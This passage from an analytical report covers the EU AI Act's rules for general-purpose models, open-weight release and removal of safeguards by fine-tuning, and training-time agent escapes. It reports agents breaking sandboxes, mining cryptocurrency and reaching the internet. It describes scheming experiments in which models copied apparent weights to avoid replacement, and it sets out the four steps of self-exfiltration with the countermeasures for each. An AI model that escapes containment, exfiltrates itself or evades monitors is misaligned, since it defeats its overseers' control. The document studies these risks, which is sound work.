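Until a European standard exists, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

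The second duty, in Article 55(1)(b), covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use". A provider that assessed only how customers might use a finished model would therefore omit part of the assessment. Under Recital 114, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page, the necessary evaluations of a model should also take place "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

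The word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) has limits, though. The article concerns systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market or society and can spread at scale along the value chain. When the agent in our earlier example breaks into a stranger's server during training, the damage to that one server probably does not meet this definition, although a general ability to break into servers might. Under Recital 97, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, model providers' obligations apply once the model is on the market. A duty to deal with risks from development therefore does not automatically let the AI Office intervene during development. Lawyers also disagree about how far the research exemption extends.

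Recital 110 names specific risks, including major accidents, weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model pursues something its developers did not want and they cannot easily stop it. The recital also lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). Such risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle, and they vary with its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

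That passage covers all four hazards at least partly. The lifecycle it refers to includes training, and its mention of models training other models applies when a laboratory uses a model internally to train its successor. It also mentions models copying themselves, which self-exfiltration involves, and its references to release methods and the removal of safeguards are relevant to open weights. A recital cannot create duties, but courts and authorities use recitals to interpret the articles. A provider would struggle to argue that self-replication was too speculative to include in an Article 55 assessment when the legislators had put it in the preamble.

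### What providers took on and what stayed with deployers

The 2023 agreement gave developers model-level duties that the 2021 proposal had not assigned to anyone. People often describe this as moving responsibility from deployers to developers, but deployers kept all their duties.

| Task | 2021 proposal | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the general-purpose model | No one | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
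| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No one | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents involving the model | No one | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Secure the model and its infrastructure | No one | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it | Provider of the system | Provider of the system |
| Oversee a high-risk system in use | User, following the provider's measures | Deployer, through competent people it appoints |

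The last row matters most for our agency. The recruiter must still check the rankings, whatever the laboratory has done. Article 55 does not require a laboratory to have a person watch each customer's use of its model, which would hardly be possible with thousands of customers. It does not expressly require a person to watch the laboratory's own training runs either. A laboratory might well decide that it needs such a person to mitigate a systemic risk, but Article 55 leaves the choice of measures open, whereas Article 26 requires the agency to appoint an overseer.

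In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) defends this division on the principle that duties should follow control. The developer controls the design, the training data and the built-in safeguards, while the deployer controls who uses the system, for what, and with what human checks. But Teichmann goes too far in reading Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose models, as a duty to mitigate risks before release. That article covers documentation, information and copyright. The duty to mitigate is in Article 55, which applies only to models in the upper tier.

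### Regulating models or regulating uses

The three governments lacked the votes to prevail in 2023, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have since defended their argument better. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. For example, a persuasive email written by a model can serve a marketing campaign or a fraud, depending on the link it contains, who receives it and what the sender plans to do. The model doesn't have this information, and a test of the model alone would miss it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse elsewhere, for example in email filters.

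This is convincing for misuse and for most of what the high-risk rules cover. Whether our ranking software harms applicants depends heavily on whether somebody reads the rejected CVs, and no evaluation at the laboratory can determine that. The Act reflects this by leaving human oversight of recruitment with the vendor and the agency.

The three governments' claim that the risks lie in application is weaker for hazards that arise before anyone has a use in mind, since a law on applications could not govern an agent that breaks out of its training environment. In 2023, supporters of rules for models had to rely largely on predictions of such hazards. By August 2026, OpenAI had paused models in its own research clusters after a security incident, which is hard to reconcile with the governments' claim.

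The break-in is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that safety depends on context. The laboratory had given the agent tools, rewarded it for passing tests and left an internet connection badly configured. The same weights on a sealed machine would have harmed nobody. But the laboratory created that context, and no one else could have changed it. If safety depends on context, the duty should fall on whoever controls the context, and before release that is the provider. On this view, the premise supports the duty in Article 55 to deal with risks from development, even though others use it to argue against rules for models.

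Their objection is stronger against the 10^25 threshold. Training compute is a property of the model alone, so it is the same whether the model runs offline or has access to a bank's computers. Kutterer doubts that the rules clearly abandon the EU's risk-based approach, as critics had charged, but she too sees a problem in tying systemic risk to highly capable models, and she asks for clearer benchmarks. The best defence of the threshold is that it only determines which providers must assess systemic risk. The assessment itself has to consider tools, autonomy and release, which are all matters of context.

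A compute threshold misclassifies some models in both directions. If a model is above the threshold but harmless, its provider can try to rebut the presumption. A dangerous model below the threshold is more worrying, because better data and training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. Its provider must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but without the presumption, someone must first establish that it has them. The provider has the best evidence and little reason to volunteer it. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary.

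## Open-weight models, which anyone can run, 2023–2026

A dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold is harder to deal with once its provider has published the weights, because the provider can no longer monitor or recall it. The provider can take down the download page and release a safer version, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

### Safeguards and users after publication

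Safeguards are weaker in an open-weight model. Post-training adjusts a model's weights to make it likely to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Many providers also run separate programs on their own computers to check a model's inputs and outputs. A downloaded copy lacks these checks unless the user installs a replacement.

Many users of open-weight models have no duties under the AI Act. Private users fall outside its definition of a deployer. A fraudster who makes a living from romance scams probably is a deployer, but the duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and writing fake love letters is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a model to commit a crime, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

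An open-weight model isn't always fully open-source. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek published the trained parameters of its R1 model but not its complete training data or code. Others can run and modify R1, but they can't rebuild it or check everything that went into it.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta began publishing weights itself with Llama 2 that July, and the French company Mistral followed in September. In July 2024 Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

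DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, its capability and efficiency shocked investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Chinese developers have led open-weight development since. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but Meta moved away from open weights and made its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, available only through an API. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that it was billed as the world's largest open-weight model.

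Open-weight models spread quickly, and other people build on them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) puts Qwen's downloads at over 700 million and estimates that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

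The best open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, depending on the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. On that score, the lag between January and May 2026 averaged four months, or 8 points, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions model developers have not seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Kimi K3's result suggests a smaller gap, as developers ranked it above leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on a blind coding leaderboard, but this is a single leaderboard covering a single skill.

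Hardware limits who can run models with frontier performance, but not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### How well safeguards survive modification

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by removing texts on subjects such as dangerous pathogens from the training data, so that the model would never learn the material. Post-training usually teaches a model to refuse questions about these subjects but leaves the knowledge in its weights. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and tested them with questions that served as a proxy for weapons-relevant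 knowledge.

Earlier safeguards had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of training meant to remove them. The models trained on filtered data substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. This is the most encouraging result so far for publishing weights safely. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt, as a search tool might do. The models were also small, and the method suits hazards that depend on specialised facts. Hacking would be hard to filter out in the same way, because much of it is ordinary programming.

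Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company assumed that the model's safeguards would fail and measured the capabilities a skilled attacker would then have (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with web browsing, at tasks related to biological threats. Even so, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it was slightly more capable in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

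OpenAI was evaluating its own product, using the training methods and tools of 2025. The weights will stay the same while attackers' tools improve, so results like this become less reliable over time. But the evaluation's design suits an open-weight release because it does not rely on safeguards that users can remove.

### The open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not apply if someone places such a system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the Act's bans or its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes. A vendor that gave away its software for ranking job applicants would gain nothing from the exemption, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

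General-purpose models have their own exemption in Article 53(2). A provider that qualifies need not write technical documentation for the AI Office or supply information to the companies building on its model. Article 54(6) also excuses a qualifying provider outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission explains that published weights reveal little about either.

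To qualify as open-source under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or includes a clause triggered by the number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, so on the Commission's reading Llama is open-weight but not open-source. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, though a licence term will not stop someone who already intends to commit a crime.

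The exemption in Article 53(2) matters less for safety than the debate about it suggests. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk don't have to test for dangerous capabilities or reduce them, whether or not they publish the weights. If a model does carry systemic risk, the exemption lapses and Article 55 applies in full. Safety therefore depends more on which open-weight models are classified as carrying systemic risk, and several strong ones fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which that risk is presumed. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

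| Model | Weights | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 and used little more than a quarter of the training compute, yet only GPT-4 is above the threshold. This is partly because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, and the rule of thumb for training compute includes only those 22 billion. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further widens the gap between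 capability and counted compute. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

A model below the threshold can still belong in the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission expects that standard to rise as the best models improve, so an open-weight model that always trails by a few months might never meet it, even after overtaking every model that was in the upper tier two years earlier. The release of a better model elsewhere does not make the open-weight model any less able to help someone break into a hospital's network.

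The Commission could still designate such a model. Pacific Forum (2025) acknowledges this but still criticises the EU's approach to Chinese open models, which it says "treats a potential Trojan horse as a gift".

### The one-third rule

Responsibility could also pass to whoever changes a model after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was in the upper tier, the new provider must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

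For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the threshold is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

By the same rule of thumb, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach it. Two smaller modifications show how high that is.

| Modification | Compute | Share of original training | Does the modifier become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains the model on 100 million tokens of CVs | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.0006% | No |
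| Someone trains it for a harmful purpose | 10^22 FLOP | 0.026% | No |
| Someone reaches the threshold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 33% | Yes, above this point |

The harmful modification, at 10^22 operations, would have to be more than 1,200 times larger to reach the threshold. Eight chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could finish the 10^22 operations in about two weeks. The 10^22 figure is a high estimate, since the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than a tenth of that on a model of this size. If the modifier could neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold would drop to a third of 10^25 operations, which is still more than 300 times the modification's compute.

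The rule makes sense for the vendor. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a similar company that lightly tunes a model for a customer chatbot and remains only the provider of the chatbot. Without such a limit, thousands of small firms would take on the duties of an AI laboratory. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the test now and calls the test forward-looking.

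But compute is a poor measure of how harmful a change is. The one-third rule suits changes that add substantial new abilities, which usually take a lot of training. Removing a safeguard takes little training, because the ability it restricted is already in the weights.

The Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes systemic risk significantly at any level of compute, since its compute test is only indicative. This argument would seldom help, because the modifier may be anonymous, and someone who keeps the modified model at home has not placed it on the market and so is not a provider.

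### Why the release decision carries so much weight

The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller modifications. A provider of an upper-tier model should therefore include these in its Article 55 assessment and consider, before release, what the model could do once someone had removed its safeguards. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came close to this, although Epoch AI estimates that the model was below the threshold.

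Before releasing a model's weights, the provider can choose to withhold them, offer the model through an API for some months and watch how people misuse it, or publish a weaker version. After release, it can warn people and help defenders, but it can't withdraw the capability.

A provider that wants the protection described in *Deep Ignorance* must filter the data before pre-training, perhaps months before anyone knows how capable the model will be. If it finds in final tests that the model is dangerous, it can only retrain at great expense, rely on weaker safeguards or keep the weights private.

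### The dispute over added risk

Supporters of open weights have a strong case. Outsiders can examine a published model without its developer's permission and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. A hospital can run one without patients' records leaving its own machines. Open models also put pressure on prices. The Chinese commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% by switching from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4.

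Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have released them, and this has advantages too. According to Huxiu, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline worldwide in June 2026, and European companies began to worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. A company that holds the weights cannot be cut off this way, but it has to run the model itself. The Centre for Future Generations warns that most European organisations would need scarce engineers to do so, or have to rely on a patchwork of outside services.

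Supporters of open release ask how much a released model adds to what criminals can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). By that standard, a study showing that a model gives dangerous advice proves little if the same advice turns up in a web search, or if existing defences would stop anyone who followed it. The researchers reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

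Measuring what a release adds to existing tools is a sound test, but the result depends on the baseline. If "existing tools" include the open model released last month, almost every release adds little. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the top score among open-weight models in Epoch AI's data rose in four steps, from 142 for DeepSeek-R1 to 152 for Kimi K2.6. No step was larger than 4 points, but together they exceeded the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A laboratory could truthfully have called each release a small addition, so a regulator also needs a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any open-weight model from the past two years.

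The evidence has also changed since 2024, especially on hacking. Firefox's developers publish corrections to its code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Z.ai cannot block anyone who does this with a downloaded copy.

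Supporters can fairly reply that defenders have the same model, and that software makers should release patches faster. Closed models also reach a given level of hacking skill six or seven months earlier than open-weight ones, which gives defenders time to prepare if they get access first. But small organisations often install updates late, and an attacker needs only one of them to be slow. The case for publishing weights remains strong for models well behind the frontier, and OpenAI's results suggest that gpt-oss added little biological risk in 2025. For models near the frontier of hacking ability, it is no longer safe to assume that the added risk is small.

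### What the AI Office has done

A Chinese laboratory with no European office can still have duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, and it regards the developer as the provider even if another company runs the repository. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and the original R1, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

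DeepSeek drew early attention from European officials, who told the US think tank CSIS for its analysis *DeepSeek* that the company's success might encourage rivals to skimp on safeguards to release similar models quickly. The AI Office was monitoring the company closely over possible government surveillance, military applications and criminal misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

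The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the summary of their training data. Open-source providers must publish that summary too. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. They came from different regions, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), so Chinese companies may have been among them.

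Huxiu reports that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content by August 2026, but no Chinese model developer had.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end most use of a closed model within hours. For an open-weight model, it could remove the official download and make European companies wary of using it, but it would not erase copies already downloaded. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, which work best before release and with providers that want to cooperate.

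Providers' claims are also hard to check. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including figures for compute. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but the number of training tokens is harder to establish, and a provider just above the 10^25 threshold has an obvious reason to understate it. EuroProspects says that partial compliance is already the norm among open-source providers and that regulators lack the means to check their documents. The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

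The AI Office has struggled to get access to some closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, but it can download an open one and test it without the developer's permission. EU agencies are already evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the purpose as learning what different technologies can do while the EU strengthens its cyber defences. That is not the same as enforcing the Act, but similar tests could give the Commission evidence for designating a model whose compute is below the threshold, though by then the weights would already be public.

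## Training runs and self-exfiltration, 2024–2026

An agent can cause harm during training, before a company publishes the model's weights. The training agent that broke into a stranger's server was hypothetical, but since late 2025 an Alibaba-affiliated team and OpenAI have both described real agents that made unauthorised outside connections during training.

### How reinforcement learning lets an agent act

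*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on building an agent called ROME, divides the reinforcement learning of agents into three stages. In the rollout stage, the model attempts a task, often over many turns. In each turn, the model issues a command, and a computer runs it and returns the result. In the reward stage, software scores the whole attempt. The training stage adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated model attempts more tasks.

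An agent's commands take effect during the rollout, before the attempt is scored. A low score can make an action rarer in later attempts but can't undo it. If the score depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests, harmful actions along the way don't lower it. The model also changes with each training cycle, so a safety test of one version is only indirect evidence about later versions.

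Developers therefore confine the commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. ROME's software gave each task its own sandbox with restricted network access, and could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Sealing them completely would be safest, but an agent learning to search or install software needs material to search and a source of software. Developers provide these through controlled connections or substitutes, such as a stored copy of the web. A mistake in the setup can give the agent more access than the developers intended.

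People cannot check the commands one by one. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million recorded attempts. At ten minutes each, reading a million would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. The "human in the loop" oversight in the 2019 guidelines is not feasible here, so people have to rely on software to monitor the run and alert them.

### Unauthorised connections and mining by ROME

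Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted ROME's developers to a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

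In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and diverted graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) brought the episode to wider attention and noted that cryptocurrency gives agents a way to participate in the economy.

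There is little reason to doubt the basic facts, since the account is unflattering to the team that published it and the engineers considered ordinary explanations first. The cause is less certain: the team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, but a model trained on huge amounts of code has presumably also been exposed to text about mining, and matching timestamps cannot separate the two influences. The team responded by planting hazards in ordinary training tasks and adding examples of safe solutions.

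ROME was not a frontier model. It has fewer than 100 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose 235-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The ROME team added about 800 billion tokens of pre-training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Even if training ROME had taken as much compute as the larger Qwen model plus this addition, the total would be about 5.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly half the AI Act's threshold. The Act's presumption of systemic risk would therefore not apply to ROME. Unless ROME were classified as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, its provider would have no duty under Article 55 to assess risks from development.

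### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start of the pause to late July, shortly after OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it made the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to test the safeguards.

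OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" level to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A rule that begins at Critical would not cover an agent like ROME, which caused trouble at a much lower level of ability. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and that it would revise the framework.

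The August changes included stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and network barriers designed so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any written reasoning. If a serious security breach looks likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

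OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. *Let It Flow* cites research attributing roughly 70% of the overhead in reinforcement learning to rollouts. If both figures applied to the same run, monitoring every rollout would add about 14% to the computing required. That is a substantial increase for a company competing with rivals, but a small burden compared with a two-week stoppage.

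Before it introduced new rules in August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every training run that used tools. The evaluation organisation METR reported in October 2026 that reinforcement learning runs had gone unmonitored when it began testing OpenAI's system. The August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

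### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced the new controls, an agent in training reached the internet again. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for a search task (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026), but a gap in the network restrictions let it send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the controls, and concludes that the controls were insufficient.

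The monitoring worked better than the barrier. It flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as live internet access presumably would be, the run stopped about two hours later than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allowed.

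OpenAI's safety case for the run, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and the monitors detected it, but detection alone did not end the run. A safety case for a training run also needs evidence that people or software can stop the run in time.

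OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, the company investigated the gap and added blocks in two independent layers of its network.

The harm seems to have been slight, since the agent only asked a chatbot some questions. But the episode is strong evidence about containment, because OpenAI had just spent weeks rebuilding its defences, had every reason to get them right, and still missed a gap that the agent found while trying to complete an ordinary task.

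### Controls described in November

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that, given current research, developers cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. The company therefore surrounds a research model with three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers.

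日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more strictly than ordinary use. Research models have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers may also run them on a larger scale than customers do, and OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Finally, a model in training carries out vast numbers of actions that nobody examines individually.

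The company's new stop mechanism addresses the September failure most directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. The system also alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

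In September, detecting the agent took about 15 minutes and stopping it took another two and a half hours. With the same detection time, an automatic stop would have left the agent about 16 minutes. But in 16 minutes, 10,000 agents that each issued a command every ten seconds could still issue nearly a million commands. The barriers must therefore provide most of the protection, and faster stopping mainly limits the damage when one of them fails.

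Outsiders know about most of these controls only from OpenAI's descriptions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. OpenAI itself designed and conducts the safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it outside the research environment.

### The steps of self-exfiltration

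An agent can reach the internet without copying its weights out. The September agent sent out questions, and ROME opened a connection and used computing power that was already available. Self-exfiltration is much harder because the model has to complete four steps.

| Step | What the model needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | A route from its sandbox to the machines that store them | Separation between sandboxes and weight storage |
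| Transfer | An outgoing connection and enough time | Limits on outgoing data, and alerts |
| Outside computing power | Money and an account, or machines it has hacked | Identity checks, payment checks and ordinary security |
| Continued operation | Software to run the copy, a way to pay, and recovery after failures | Hosts or authorities that find the copy and shut it down |

A model doesn't automatically have access to its own weights. ROME's training software ran the model separately from the commands it issued. In such a design, an agent that searched every file in its sandbox would not find its own weights, and would have to break into other machines to get them.

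The transfer takes time because the files are large. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model, stored at two bytes per parameter, occupies 810 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer that in 1.8 hours, less than the time the September agent stayed online. If the developer allowed only ten gigabytes a day to leave the machines that store the weights, the transfer would take 81 days. Such a limit works even if nobody knows what the model is trying to do, but it is awkward for a company that must send large files between its own data centres.

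To run, the copy needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its 810 gigabytes of weights, and more in practice. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, sixteen would cost about $770 a day. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the rental cost sharply but make the model somewhat worse. Mining, as ROME did, is one way for an agent to turn computing power into money without a bank account, though an agent that had to rent its chips might well earn less than it spent.

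### Replication experiments

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, to software that let them run commands, and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The models already had access to their weights and to a computer that could run them, so the experiment skipped the hardest steps. It showed that models far from the frontier could set up a second copy of themselves.

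The same month, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, tested what models would choose to do. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, they gave each model a goal, let it discover documents indicating that the developer planned to replace it, and gave it access to a file that appeared to contain its weights. In a minority of runs, some models tried to copy the file to another server. The file was a dummy and the researchers had arranged the situation to invite the attempt, so the result gives little indication of how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

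RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tested the separate skills more systematically. Black and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, getting weights out, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. The five models tested could rent cloud servers, write self-spreading programs and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. The researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at that time.

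The best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. These scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a score of 50% means:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067

A model could therefore reach 50% while failing 93% of its attempts. A failure rate that high is reassuring if the model gets only one attempt, but much less so if thousands of copies are running at once.

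Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of the four steps, for example, would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6^4), but in ten independent attempts it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, since the same security barrier would stop every copy and the first failure might alert the developer.

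In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Abilities relevant to some of the steps have grown since. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a Critical rating in cybersecurity, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model would be better at reaching protected weights and taking over outside machines. The rating does not measure whether it could keep a copy running for months, so it can only partly replace a test of the whole sequence.

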